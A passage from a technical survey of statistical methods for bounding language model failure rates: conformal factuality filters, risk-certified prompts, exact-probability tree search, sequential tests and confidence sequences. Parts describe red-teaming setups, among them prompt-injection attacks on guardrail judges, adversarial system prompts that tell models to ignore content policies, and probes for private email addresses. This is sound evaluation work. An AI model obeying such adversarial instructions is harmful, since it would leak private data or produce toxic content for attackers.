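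For calibration, people check which claims in each answer are true. A question's nonconformity score is the lowest threshold such that the filter leaves only true claims at that threshold and at every higher one. If the most frequent false claim appears in three of the five extra answers, the score is just above 3, and that threshold also deletes any true claim that appears in three or fewer. Every question has a score because deleting the whole answer leaves no false claims. The score at the usual rank becomes the threshold for all future questions. A filtered answer can contain a false claim only if its question's score exceeds that threshold, which happens with probability at most δ.

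Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 biography requests, 50 search queries and 50 maths problems. They labelled the claims themselves after finding extensive errors in earlier crowd-sourced labels. For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 30% to 80%, and the filter removed about half the claims. Raising this share by 15 points meant removing about a quarter of the claims for search queries and a tenth for maths problems.

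Over 1,000 random splits into 25 calibration and 25 test questions, the average matched the target closely, but results for individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 points. The theory predicts much of this variation. For an 80% target and 25 calibration questions, the Beta distribution has a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and grading only 25 test answers adds more noise. A user with 25 labelled questions gets 80% on average but could easily have a threshold that gives 70%.

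The method judges each claim separately. This suits a biography better than a proof, because a true step in a proof may depend on one that the filter has deleted. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore uses a graph of the dependencies between claims, so that the filtered answer remains a coherent argument. The guarantee still holds, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that it assumes access to the true dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice.

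*IntroConformal* (2026), a method for models that describe images, instead limits the expected share of false claims among those kept. The same percentage is a much weaker guarantee here. If every answer kept ten claims and one was false, the expected share would be 10%, yet every answer would contain an error.

### The filtered system and the raw model

All these guarantees apply to the model together with its filter. Filtering reduced the share of GPT-4's biographies containing a false claim from about 70% to 20%. Results for the filtered system therefore don't bound the raw model's failure probability; that requires a Clopper–Pearson limit computed from unfiltered answers.

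A conformal threshold can describe the raw model if the tester reports it without using it to filter outputs. For example, the tester might report that at most 10% of the model's responses have a toxicity score above 0.3. The tester chooses the 10% tolerance in advance and computes the 0.3 threshold from the sample. With Clopper–Pearson, the tester instead chooses the failure criterion in advance and computes a bound on the failure rate.

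How much a filter removes depends on the raw model. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a minimum for systems that either answer or abstain. Let μ be the raw failure probability, α the highest failure probability allowed among the answers given, and a the share of inputs on which the system abstains. Failures among the answers make up at most α(1 − a) of all inputs, and failures among the abstentions at most a. Hence μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a, which rearranges to

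a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

On a standard test of finding names in news text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 24%. To meet a 10% error limit, it must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. A 3-billion-parameter model with an error of 42% must abstain on at least 35.6%. On a set of open search questions, where the average error across five models was 80%, the minimum abstention rate is 78%. A better score or a larger calibration sample cannot lower these minimums.

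Kotte's limit applies only to the answers given, whereas conformal factuality counts an empty answer as a success. Suppose a filter empties half of all answers, and 10% of all answers still contain a false claim. The system meets a 90% target, yet a user who gets a non-empty answer has a 20% chance of a false claim. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore report the share of non-empty answers and their accuracy separately. They tested conformal factuality on models that receive reference documents along with the question, and found that high targets often left little or nothing of the answer.

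They also broke exchangeability on purpose. When they calibrated the filter on Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 data and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems. In another experiment, they replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims in test answers with plausible falsehoods, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding enough falsehoods to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but the filter then left many more answers empty. The guarantee therefore applies only to the combination of model, questions and filter used in calibration, and a tester who changes any of them needs fresh calibration data or a correction for the changed distribution.

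### Choosing a system prompt under a risk limit

Developers can also keep a system within a limit by choosing its system prompt. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) runs each prompt from a fixed list of candidates on the same sample of user queries and assigns every response a loss, such as a toxicity score. For each candidate, the method computes an upper bound on some summary of the losses and keeps the candidate if the bound is low enough. The summary can be the mean, a quantile, the average of the worst cases, or the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the losses fall across users. The guarantee is calibration-conditional, meaning that with the stated confidence, every prompt the method keeps meets the requirement.

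In their main experiment, they used 3,500 queries to choose among 20 system prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters. They required that 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score of at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. If a score above 0.05 counts as a failure, the tolerated failure rate is 7.5%. Since nothing filters the responses, the claim is about the model as prompted.

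The prompt with the best average helpfulness exceeded the limit on new queries. Its response at the 92.5% point of the toxicity distribution was advice on sabotaging a roller coaster. The most helpful prompt that met the requirement stayed within the limit. The two prompts differed only slightly in wording. The first contained instructions to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the second contained instructions to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. It would be hard to predict from the wording which was safer.

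Testing many candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, address this in a newer application, language models that read inputs or outputs and decide whether to block them. They want a system prompt that lets through as much harmless material as possible while missing at most a share α of attacks. Their first method, CPS, generates 20 prompts from training data, tests them all on separate data, and divides the allowed chance of error by 20. To show with 90% confidence that it misses at most 10% of attacks, a single prompt would have to catch 22 out of 22, whereas each of 20 candidates has to catch 51 out of 51.

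CPS fails if none of its 20 prompts is good enough. The second method, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts based on earlier test results. This would invalidate an ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit, as fitting a design to its sample does. CRISP therefore accesses those results only through a procedure that releases very little information. If the limit computed from the training data is already the more cautious one, the procedure confirms this and reveals nothing else. Otherwise it returns a rounded figure and uses part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

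In 12 prompt-injection settings (two judge models, two datasets and three risk limits), CPS found an acceptable prompt in eight and CRISP in all 12. Every selected prompt stayed within its limit on fresh test data. Stricter limits made the prompts less useful. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on one dataset, CRISP's prompt for a 10% limit missed 2% of attacks but let through only 58% of harmless inputs. Its prompt for a 30% limit missed 20% of attacks and let through 86% of harmless inputs.

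The guarantee covers one attempt per attack, with attacks drawn from the same mix as the test data. It doesn't cover repeated attempts, but Jawad and colleagues tested them by letting an attacker try up to 100 variants of each attack. CRISP's strictest prompt missed at most 7%, compared with 80% for a prompt from GEPA, an optimiser with no risk limit.

### Groups of inputs and single inputs

Marginal and calibration-conditional coverage both average over new inputs, so a system can meet a 90% target while failing badly on some kinds of question. Users would prefer 90% coverage for each question separately. Vovk (2012) and Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021) showed that no method can guarantee this for every distribution unless its answers are trivial.

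This is because a calibration sample contains almost no information about any one rare input. Two situations could be identical except that, in the second, all the model's claims in response to one rare question are false. To be valid in the second situation, the filter must delete the whole answer to that question with probability at least 1 − δ. If the question is rare enough, the calibration data will almost certainly be the same in both situations, so the filter must delete the answer about as often in the first. The same is true of every other rare question, so the filter must delete nearly all answers to such questions. The argument doesn't apply to a question common enough to appear many times in the sample, because the tester can calibrate on that question alone.

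Testers can, however, guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance by computing a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, tested this on medical questions with an 80% coverage target, dividing the answers into three groups by their risk of false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold achieved 80% coverage overall, but 84% in the lowest-risk group and 73% in the highest, and it kept only 6% of the claims. The new method, MACI, which uses separate thresholds, achieved 79% to 80% in all three groups and kept 71% of the claims.

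Most of the gain in retained claims probably comes from better scoring, because separate thresholds on their own tend to make a filter remove more claims. MACI combines truth estimates from three language models for each claim, then multiplies the results across claims so that the score reflects the chance that every retained claim is true. Even so, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of claims retained from 71% to 30%.

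Each group needs at least nine calibration cases of its own for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target. With fewer, the only valid filter deletes everything. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that call software tools. It sets a separate threshold and risk budget for each type of field in a tool call. It pools the high-risk types that it can't certify individually, so the guarantee for those types holds only on average across the pool. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) instead lets the threshold vary with features of the input, which improved reliability within subgroups in its experiments.

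## Statistical model checking: testing and exploring text generation

In the examples so far, a grader could judge each finished output as a whole, checking for a wrong label, a toxic response, or a false claim. Other requirements concern the order of steps. For example, an agent should ask for confirmation before it deletes files, and a program that writes web pages should close every tag it opens.

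Model checking is a method for verifying such requirements. The user describes the system as a set of states with possible moves between them. The model checker examines every reachable state and either proves that the requirement always holds or finds a sequence of steps that breaks it. If the system moves at random, a probabilistic model checker calculates the exact probability that the requirement holds.

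Systems often have too many states to check every one. Twenty components with ten states each have 10²⁰ combined states, and each additional ten-state component multiplies the total by ten. Statistical model checking avoids this "state explosion" by simulating the system many times, checking each run against the requirement, and drawing a statistical conclusion from the results. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a neural network chooses the actions in a simulated driving problem. The tester needs an executable model of the road but doesn't have to look inside the network. The number of runs needed depends on the required precision and confidence, not on the number of states.

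### Requirements on a sequence of steps

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that reads a document symbol by symbol and decides whether it is valid XML. In every document the network accepts, each opening tag should eventually be followed by a closing tag of the same type. For one type of tag, this is

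G(open → F close)

G means "at every step from here on", and F means "at this step or a later one". A document breaks the rule if it opens an author tag, closes it, opens another and then ends. A document with two opening tags followed by one closing tag satisfies the rule, because the formula doesn't require the numbers of opening and closing tags to match.

For a system that writes such documents at random, the requirement might be

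P≥0.99 [G(open → F close)]

which means that a run satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.99. If a run that breaks the formula counts as a failure, this is a claim with a tolerance of 1%. A short program that reads the finished document can act as the grader.

If a rule says that something must never happen, such as G(not harmful), the grader can stop reading at the first violation because no continuation can undo it. If a rule says that something must eventually happen, such as an open tag being closed, the grader has to wait until the response ends to confirm a violation, since the tag may still close later. Language models normally have a maximum response length, so every run ends.

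### Choosing the number of runs

The simplest method fixes the number of runs, n, in advance and estimates the probability by the share of runs that pass. Hoeffding's inequality, which for pass-or-fail results is also known as the Okamoto bound, limits the probability that this estimate is wrong by more than a margin w to at most 2e^(−2nw²). Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/β)/(2w²)

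With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, and halving the margin takes four times as many. Khmelnitsky and colleagues based their test on this inequality, but the test passed only when no sampled document broke the rule. For such a test, 299 consecutive passes would be enough at the same margin and confidence, according to the zero-failure formula.

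Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the results so far to determine when to stop testing. The tester chooses two pass probabilities to tell apart, say 0.99 and 0.97, and an acceptable chance of each kind of error, say 1%. The test tracks a ratio, R, which is the probability of the results so far if the pass probability is 0.97, divided by their probability if it is 0.99. R starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.99 (about 0.98), and each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 (3). The tester accepts the system when R falls to 0.01/0.99 (1/99) and rejects it when R reaches 0.99/0.01 (99).

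If no run fails, the test accepts after 226 runs. Each failure cancels about 54 passes, because undoing a tripling takes that many multiplications by 0.98. With one failure, the test accepts after 279 passes, or 280 runs in total. If the first five runs all fail, the test rejects.

The stopping rule controls the error probabilities directly. Any sequence of results that leads to acceptance is at most 1/99 as probable when the pass probability is 0.97 as when it is 0.99. Summing over all such sequences shows that a system with a pass probability of 0.97 is accepted with probability at most 1/99, or 1.01%. A tester who instead recalculates an ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit after every run and stops at the first good result will be wrong more often than the stated confidence allows.

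Acceptance rules out a pass probability of 0.97 or below, so it supports the claim that the failure probability is under 3%, at roughly 99% confidence. It doesn't show that the pass probability is 0.99. The tester has agreed to tolerate either decision in the indifference region between the two values. A fixed run planned for the 3% claim would have needed only 152 passes without a failure. The sequential test takes 74 more runs because it lets the tester continue after a failure.

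When the true pass probability is 0.99, the sequential test takes about 490 runs on average, compared with roughly 1,000 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. When the probability is near 0.98, the sequential test also averages about 1,000 runs, and an individual test can take much longer.

Researchers applied the test to neural networks before the current generation of language models. Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, trained networks and other classifiers to predict whether a physical system, such as a quadcopter, would reach an unsafe state. They used the test to check the classifiers' accuracy and rate of missed warnings, with an indifference region only 0.2 percentage points wide. Each of the 48 tests needed between 200 and 28,500 samples, and all but three needed at most 10,000.

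In *SOCRATES* (Pham, Li and Sun, 2020), the statistical test accepted a small network after 300 samples, at a target pass probability of 0.95. A directed search then took less than a second to find an input that broke the requirement. Of 2,494 tasks, the search found a violation in about 1,000 and the test with a 0.99 target accepted 2,280, so more than 770 tasks must have passed the test despite a known violation. Both results can be correct, because a search can find inputs that random sampling almost never draws.

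### Adding up exact probabilities

Statistical model checking treats the system as a black box that produces runs, but a language model with open weights provides more information. A single computation through the network, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the exact probability of that response, so the tester doesn't have to wait for it to appear in a random sample.

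All possible responses to one prompt form a tree that branches at every token. In principle a tester could grade every complete response and add up the probabilities of the failures, which would give q(x), the failure probability for prompt x, without any sampling. But even a model with 53 tokens and responses of 20 tokens has about 10³⁴ strings to check. The practical solution is to explore part of the tree and keep track of the rest. If the failures found so far have total probability F and the unexplored branches have total probability U, then

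F ≤ q(x) ≤ F + U

Both limits are certain, because at worst everything unexplored is a failure and at best none of it is.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model that answers a request to list files by writing a shell command. Commands that delete files or change permissions count as failures. The first forward pass gives a probability of 60% to the harmless listing command and 12% to the deletion command, and divides the rest among three other commands and an empty response. After eight forward passes, the search has confirmed 58% of the probability as acceptable and 9% as failures, leaving 33% unexplored. The failure probability is therefore between 9% and 42%. If the search instead counts a whole branch as a failure as soon as a forbidden command appears, the lower limit rises to 17% and the search needs three fewer forward passes.

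Computing exact probabilities can also reveal failures that may not appear in ordinary use. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) studies a small GPT-2 model that plans the sequence of operations for manufacturing a part, given six features such as its geometry and tolerance. Each plan should start with one shaping operation, continue with any refinements, and leave surface finishing to the end. In the version trained on 1% of the data, the most probable violation found started with grinding, a finishing operation, and had a probability of 0.35%. The model never produces this plan when it always chooses the most probable token. With random sampling, a tester would need about 855 plans for that part to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

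### Which branches to explore

Wadhwa and colleagues' tool, BEAVER, always explores the most probable remaining branch next. It stops when no remaining branch has a probability above a chosen cut-off, or when it reaches its limit on forward passes. They prove that no other order of exploration reaches the cut-off in fewer passes. The method suits fairly common failures because it classifies the largest blocks of probability first.

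Nazeri and colleagues look for rare failures by steering their search towards harmful responses. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, average the model's internal activations over each group, and take the difference as a "harmful direction". The search favours partial responses that are both probable and aligned with this direction. This search uses half the computation, and extending the most promising partial responses uses the other half. A poor direction would make the search less productive, but the lower limit would still be correct because it includes only the exact probabilities of responses that the grader has marked as harmful.

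The experiments used four prompts, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. Random sampling never found a harmful response, so its lower limits were all zero. The directed search produced positive lower limits in nearly every setting, ranging from about 10⁻³⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. For Microsoft's Phi-4, 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 12 random responses, so the Clopper–Pearson upper limit was between 24.7% and 28.4%. The true failure probability could lie anywhere between the lower and upper limits. The lower limits also can't be used to rank the settings by risk. With the same prompt and the ten most probable tokens available at each step, the lower limit fell slightly when the temperature rose from 0.8 to 1.0, which may only mean that the search performed worse.

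In a November 2026 revision, Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two searches on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models, using their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method. A prompt counted as risky if its failure probability exceeded 10%. For toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved 47 of the 50 prompts risky, and the directed search proved 20. The directed search can't prove that a prompt is safe because it doesn't itself give an upper limit on the failure probability. The comparison favours BEAVER partly because the 10% threshold is high. At BEAVER's usual cut-off for this task, 0.1%, a harmful branch with a probability of one in a million could remain unexplored, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their search to find such branches.

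BEAVER's advantage over sampling also depends on the sampling method used for comparison. On 300 toxicity prompts, BEAVER proved Gemma risky on 281, while a sampling method with the same maximum budget proved this for only 52. That method adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it draws and ignores how often failures occur, which a Clopper–Pearson test would take into account. With that test, two toxic responses out of two already give a lower limit of 22% at 95% confidence, so a few responses would identify most of these prompts as risky. Unlike BEAVER, the test would have a small chance of error on each prompt.

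### What the unexplored part does to a result

Spieker and colleagues turn the explored tree into a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each state is a partial plan. The search stops at tokens with a probability below 0.5% and at paths whose total probability falls below one in 10,000, and both go into a "low probability" state. Paths that reach 20 tokens without finishing go into a separate state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the probability of reaching a complete plan with its operations in the right order. This result is a lower limit on the true probability, and adding the unexplored probability gives the upper limit.

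A coverage curve summarises many inputs by showing, for each threshold θ, the share of parts whose lower limit is at least θ. The table gives this share at θ = 90% for models trained on different amounts of data. Accuracy here means that the model's most probable plan matches the reference exactly.

| Share of data used for training | Accuracy | Average unexplored probability | Parts certified at 90% |
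|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.1% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
| 20% | 100% | 7.9% | 70.5% |
| 30% | 100% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 3.2% | 100% |

With training shares of 10% and above, the search found no plan that broke the ordering rule, so a part missed certification only because too much of its probability was unexplored. The 42% of parts left uncertified for the 15% model may therefore all satisfy the rule. Spieker and colleagues conclude that 30% is the smallest training share at which the rule holds across the population, which they say accuracy can't reveal, but these results don't rule out a smaller one.

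A more thorough search would probably have certified more parts. On 50 parts, the researchers went back five times to explore the branches that had left the most probability unexplored. For the 15% model, the unexplored probability then fell below 10% for at least three-quarters of these parts. If the newly explored plans also contained no violations, the certified share would be 75% or more without any change to the model. The same caution applies to the recommended temperature limit of 1.0. Coverage drops at 1.3 because the probability spreads over more branches than the search follows, so the drop is not evidence of violations.

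In the second case, a model with 87 million parameters completes molecules written as strings of text, and standard chemistry software checks whether each molecule is valid. The search found no valid molecule for 110 of 200 prompts. On the other 90, complete strings made up only about 25% of the probability on average, and valid ones about 8%, so roughly two-thirds of the probability of complete strings went to invalid molecules. The other 75% of the probability didn't lead to a complete string within the search. Because the search reached only part of the tree, its failure to find a valid molecule for the 110 prompts doesn't prove that the model can't produce one from them.

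Safe behaviour can be especially hard to certify when it takes many forms. Wadhwa and colleagues examined answers from a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. In 301 cases the thinking ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, but BEAVER could prove only one of the answers safe. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and each wording may have a probability below the cut-off.

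Lowering the cut-off lets BEAVER classify more prompts but takes more computation. For insecure code from Qwen3-4B, BEAVER couldn't classify 176 of 300 prompts as either risky or safe with a cut-off of 1%. Reducing the cut-off to 0.01% brought this down to 99, but raised the average number of forward passes per prompt from 219 to 6,126.

### From single prompts to a population

A certain limit for each prompt doesn't by itself give a limit for a population of prompts. The three studies handle this step differently.

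| Study | Result for one prompt | Result across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Spieker and colleagues | Certain lower and upper limits | Exact for the parts tested, with no confidence interval |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Certain lower limit, statistical upper limit | None |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Certain lower and upper limits | Statistical |

The manufacturing study has only 7,840 possible combinations of features, and the researchers tested every part that they hadn't used for training or validation. The certified share is therefore an exact figure for those parts, not a statistical estimate, provided each part counts equally. A factory that orders some parts far more often than others would need to weight them by order frequency. The 200 molecule prompts are not a random sample, and Spieker and colleagues don't use them to make claims about a wider population.

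Wadhwa and colleagues pair base requests with adversarial system prompts, such as instructions to ignore content policies, to form pools of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts. For each task, they draw 300 prompts uniformly at random, run BEAVER on each, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval from the number proved risky. In the earlier notation, they estimate S(t), the share of prompts with a failure probability above t, at t = 10%. With 95% confidence, all five models they tested are risky on at least 42% of the prompts designed to extract private email addresses. For toxic text, the lower limits range from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

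Such an interval counts BEAVER's unclassified prompts as not risky, so only its lower end is a valid bound on the true risky share. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the published interval is 13.8% to 22.8%, based on 54 risky prompts out of 300. Another 104 prompts were unclassified and might be risky. Counting them all as risky gives 158 out of 300 and raises the upper limit to about 58%. At 95% confidence, the true risky share is therefore between about 14% and 58%.

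The same results also bound P, the failure probability over prompts and responses together. BEAVER's bounds put the average failure probability on Qwen3-4B's 300 toxicity prompts between 9.2% and 31.6%. Extending this to the whole pool of prompts requires a margin for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality gives one, whereas Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply because each prompt now contributes a number between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a failure. The margin is 7.8 percentage points on each side, so P is between about 1% and 39% with 95% confidence. Drawing more prompts would shrink this margin, but only a deeper search of each prompt would narrow the original gap of 22 points.

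An evaluation can also sample the reasoning between the prompt and the answer. For reasoning models, BEAVER bounds the failure probability of the answer given one chain of thought, and the researchers drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts. For one model, 80 of the 164 chains that drafted code passing the security check (49%) led to an answer that BEAVER proved risky. Each verdict is certain for its chain, but the 49% is only an estimate for chains in general. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the line that made the code insecure, so the figure doesn't show that the model changed its approach between draft and answer.

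Even the limits that hold with certainty apply only to one grader, one set of weights and one way of choosing tokens, which for BEAVER is sampling at temperature 1 from the model's unmodified probabilities. They also assume that the computed probabilities are exact, although these can vary slightly between runs on real hardware. The main restriction is length, since BEAVER's experiments cover responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens. The tree grows so quickly with length that this kind of search can't handle a full-page answer or an agent's work over several hours. Random runs remain practical at those lengths, and the sequential test requires the same 226 passes whether a run takes 20 tokens or 20,000.

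## Six methods applied to the same thousand prompts

Suppose testers draw 1,000 i.i.d. prompts from a stated input distribution, take one response to each, and give every response a harm score between 0 and 1. Before the test, they set a pass mark of 0.5. Three responses score above it (0.81, 0.66 and 0.53), and the fourth-highest score is 0.42. These scores are invented to compare the methods on the same data.

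| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, one-sided, 95% confidence | At most 0.77% of responses score above 0.5 |
| Scenario program with three discards, 95% confidence | At most 0.77% of responses score above 0.42 |
| Conformal prediction | A new response exceeds the fourth-highest score 0.40% of the time, on average over samples |
| Hoeffding's inequality, 95% confidence | The failure probability is within 4.3 percentage points of 0.3% |
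| Sequential test of 0.5% against 1%, 5% errors | No decision yet |

### A fixed mark or a fixed rank

The Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.77% is the failure probability at which three or fewer failures in 1,000 prompts would have a 5% chance. The scenario program has one variable (d = 1) and discards the three highest scores (r = 3), so its binomial sum also runs from 0 to 3 and gives the same limit.

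The two claims are about different events because the testers fix the mark in advance for Clopper–Pearson, but fix only the rank for the scenario program. A developer whose policy already defines an unacceptable response needs the Clopper–Pearson claim. The scenario program's claim suits a score with no natural mark, such as the output of a toxicity classifier.

O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that the testers must choose the number of discards before they see the scores. If they use the fourth-highest score because three responses happened to exceed 0.5, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, correct for this by dividing the 5% chance of error among all 1,001 possible counts, which raises the limit here to 1.66%. In their example, a simulated oscillator with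 1,500 test runs, the same correction raised the average limit from 2.26% to 2.80%. Clopper–Pearson doesn't need the correction because its mark doesn't depend on the count.

The conformal figure of 0.40% (4/1001) and the scenario program's 0.77% are for the same threshold and come from the same Beta(4, 997) distribution. The conformal figure is the distribution's mean, which is the average over repeated samples, while 0.77% is its 95th percentile. For the one sample drawn, the confidence that the probability is at most 0.40% is only about 57%.

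The 0.40% figure is also not a limit on the model's failure probability. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, criticise three papers on control systems for reading conformal guarantees in this way. The guarantee is that new scores will seldom exceed the threshold, which here is the fourth-highest score. For example, a grader might give only 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. If at least four of the 1,000 responses fail, the threshold is 1, and no new score can exceed it, even when the response fails. A model that fails half the time would therefore satisfy the conformal guarantee almost every time.

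Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid but loose bound on the failure probability. Its margin has to be wide enough for rates near 50%, where the standard deviation over 1,000 prompts is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points at a rate of 0.3%. With three failures, even the one-sided version gives an upper limit of 4.2%, while the simple bound from Alamo and colleagues, which is designed for low failure rates, gives 0.95%. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends against using Hoeffding's inequality to estimate probabilities. For a margin of one point at 95% confidence, Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 18,445.

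### The sequential test after 1,000 responses

The sequential test compares how well failure probabilities of 0.5% and 1% fit the results. In the logarithmic form given in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026), each failure adds ln(0.01/0.005), or 0.693, to a running total, and each pass adds ln(0.99/0.995), or −0.00504. The testers accept the model if the total falls to ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.944, and reject it if the total rises to +2.944.

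After 997 passes and three failures, the total is −2.943. One more pass would bring it to −2.948 and end the test, while a failure would bring it to −2.250, and the testers would then need 138 consecutive passes to accept.

The order of the results also affects when the test ends. It would have ended after 585 responses with no failures, after 724 with one, or after 862 with two. It is still running at 1,000 only if the first failure came by response 585, the second by 724 and the third by 862. If every order is equally likely, that happens 59% of the time. In the other 41%, the testers would have accepted the model before collecting all 1,000 responses.

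In a test of fixed size, three failures in 1,000 rule out a failure probability of 1% with almost 99% confidence. The sequential test, with an error allowance of 5%, has not yet reached a result, because part of that allowance covers the earlier points at which it could have accepted. Acceptance would support only the claim that the failure probability is below 1%, at roughly 95% confidence.

### Stopping when the result looks good

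Evaluators often watch results as they arrive. Suppose a model fails slightly more than 1% of the time, and they want to report "at most 1%" with 95% confidence. They recalculate the Clopper–Pearson upper limit after every response and stop as soon as it falls to 1% or below. This happens if they have seen no failures by response 299, at most one by 473, two by 628, three by 773 or four by 913. If they had fixed any one of these sample sizes in advance, the chance of a false claim would have been just under 5%. Because they stop at whichever comes first, the chance rises to 11.8% by response 1,000.

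With no cap on the sample size, the problem gets worse. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone who keeps sampling and recalculating ordinary intervals will almost surely reach a point where the interval excludes the true value. The paper finds this mistake in most earlier work on the same problem, which invalidates that work's proofs. Software makes the mistake easy to repeat. Budde and colleagues examined ten statistical model checkers that either let the results determine the number of runs or compute that number from a target precision, and found only two whose default method for probabilities was provably sound.

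One remedy is to plan the checks in advance. If the testers check after every 200 responses, up to 1,000, they can allow a 1% chance of error at each of the five checks. Three failures in 1,000 responses then give a limit of 1.00% instead of 0.77%.

A confidence sequence lets testers check the results after every response. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value at once. One way to build it is to place an imaginary bet against each possible failure probability. Each bet starts with a stake of 1 and has no expected profit if the probability it opposes is the true one. By Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses for the same purpose, the bet against the true probability has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The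 testers discard every probability whose bet has reached 20, and the remaining probabilities form the interval.

A simple version spreads each bet evenly over all alternative failure probabilities. Averaged over those alternatives, the chance of exactly three failures in 1,000 prompts is 1/1001. The testers therefore keep every failure probability under which exactly three failures have a chance of more than 1/20,020. The largest is 1.64%, over twice the fixed-sample limit, although a bet concentrated on low failure rates would narrow the gap. In return, the testers can stop at any time, for any reason. *CELEUS* (2026) applies bets of this kind to a language model's average loss over a population of inputs, keeping the chance of a false rejection at any round below a set level.

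Hsu and Shekhar also use earlier models' results to choose which benchmark question to ask next. On some datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than their adaptive rules.

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop software takes a Bayesian approach. It stops sampling once a 97% credible interval, which depends on a prior as well as the data, is narrower than a chosen width (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). In nine experiments with a width of five percentage points, stopping early removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

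A five-point interval is far too wide for a failure rate of 0.3%. When the measured rate is below 1%, optstop by default multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual interval must be narrower than one point. None of the nine experiments had a rate low enough to trigger this rule, which Pilditch tested separately. The method can save a lot of computation on ordinary accuracy scores, but a narrow credible interval doesn't by itself guarantee that false limits will be rare at every true failure rate.

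### Twenty regions and the best result

Suppose the testers run the thousand-prompt test separately in 20 languages, and the model's failure probability in each is just above the 0.77% limit. In any one language, there is a 5% chance of three or fewer failures, which would give a limit below the true failure probability. The chance that this happens in at least one language is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the testers report only the language with the best result, their "95% confidence" claim will be false that often.

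The testers can correct for this by dividing the chance of error by 20, as Jawad and colleagues do for 20 candidate prompts. At 99.75% confidence for each language, three failures give a limit of 1.18%. All 20 limits then hold together with 95% confidence, so the testers can report whichever they like.

The correction also requires fairly few extra prompts per region, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of regions. Showing a failure rate of "at most 1%" when no failures are observed takes 299 prompts for one region, 597 in each of 20 regions, and 986 in each of 1,000. The testers don't need the correction if they name one language before the test, or if they make a single claim about a stated mixture of all 20 languages.

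A developer who patches a model after each failed test and then tests the new version faces a similar problem, but doesn't know how many versions there will be. Alamo and colleagues solve it for engineering designs by giving the kth attempt a share 6/(π²k²) of the total chance of error. These shares never add up to more than 1, however many attempts there are. For a 1% tolerance at 95% confidence, their formula requires the first version to pass 350 prompts without a failure and the tenth to pass 810. Each version needs a fresh sample, since a patch made in response to earlier failures may fix little beyond those prompts.

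### Choosing a method

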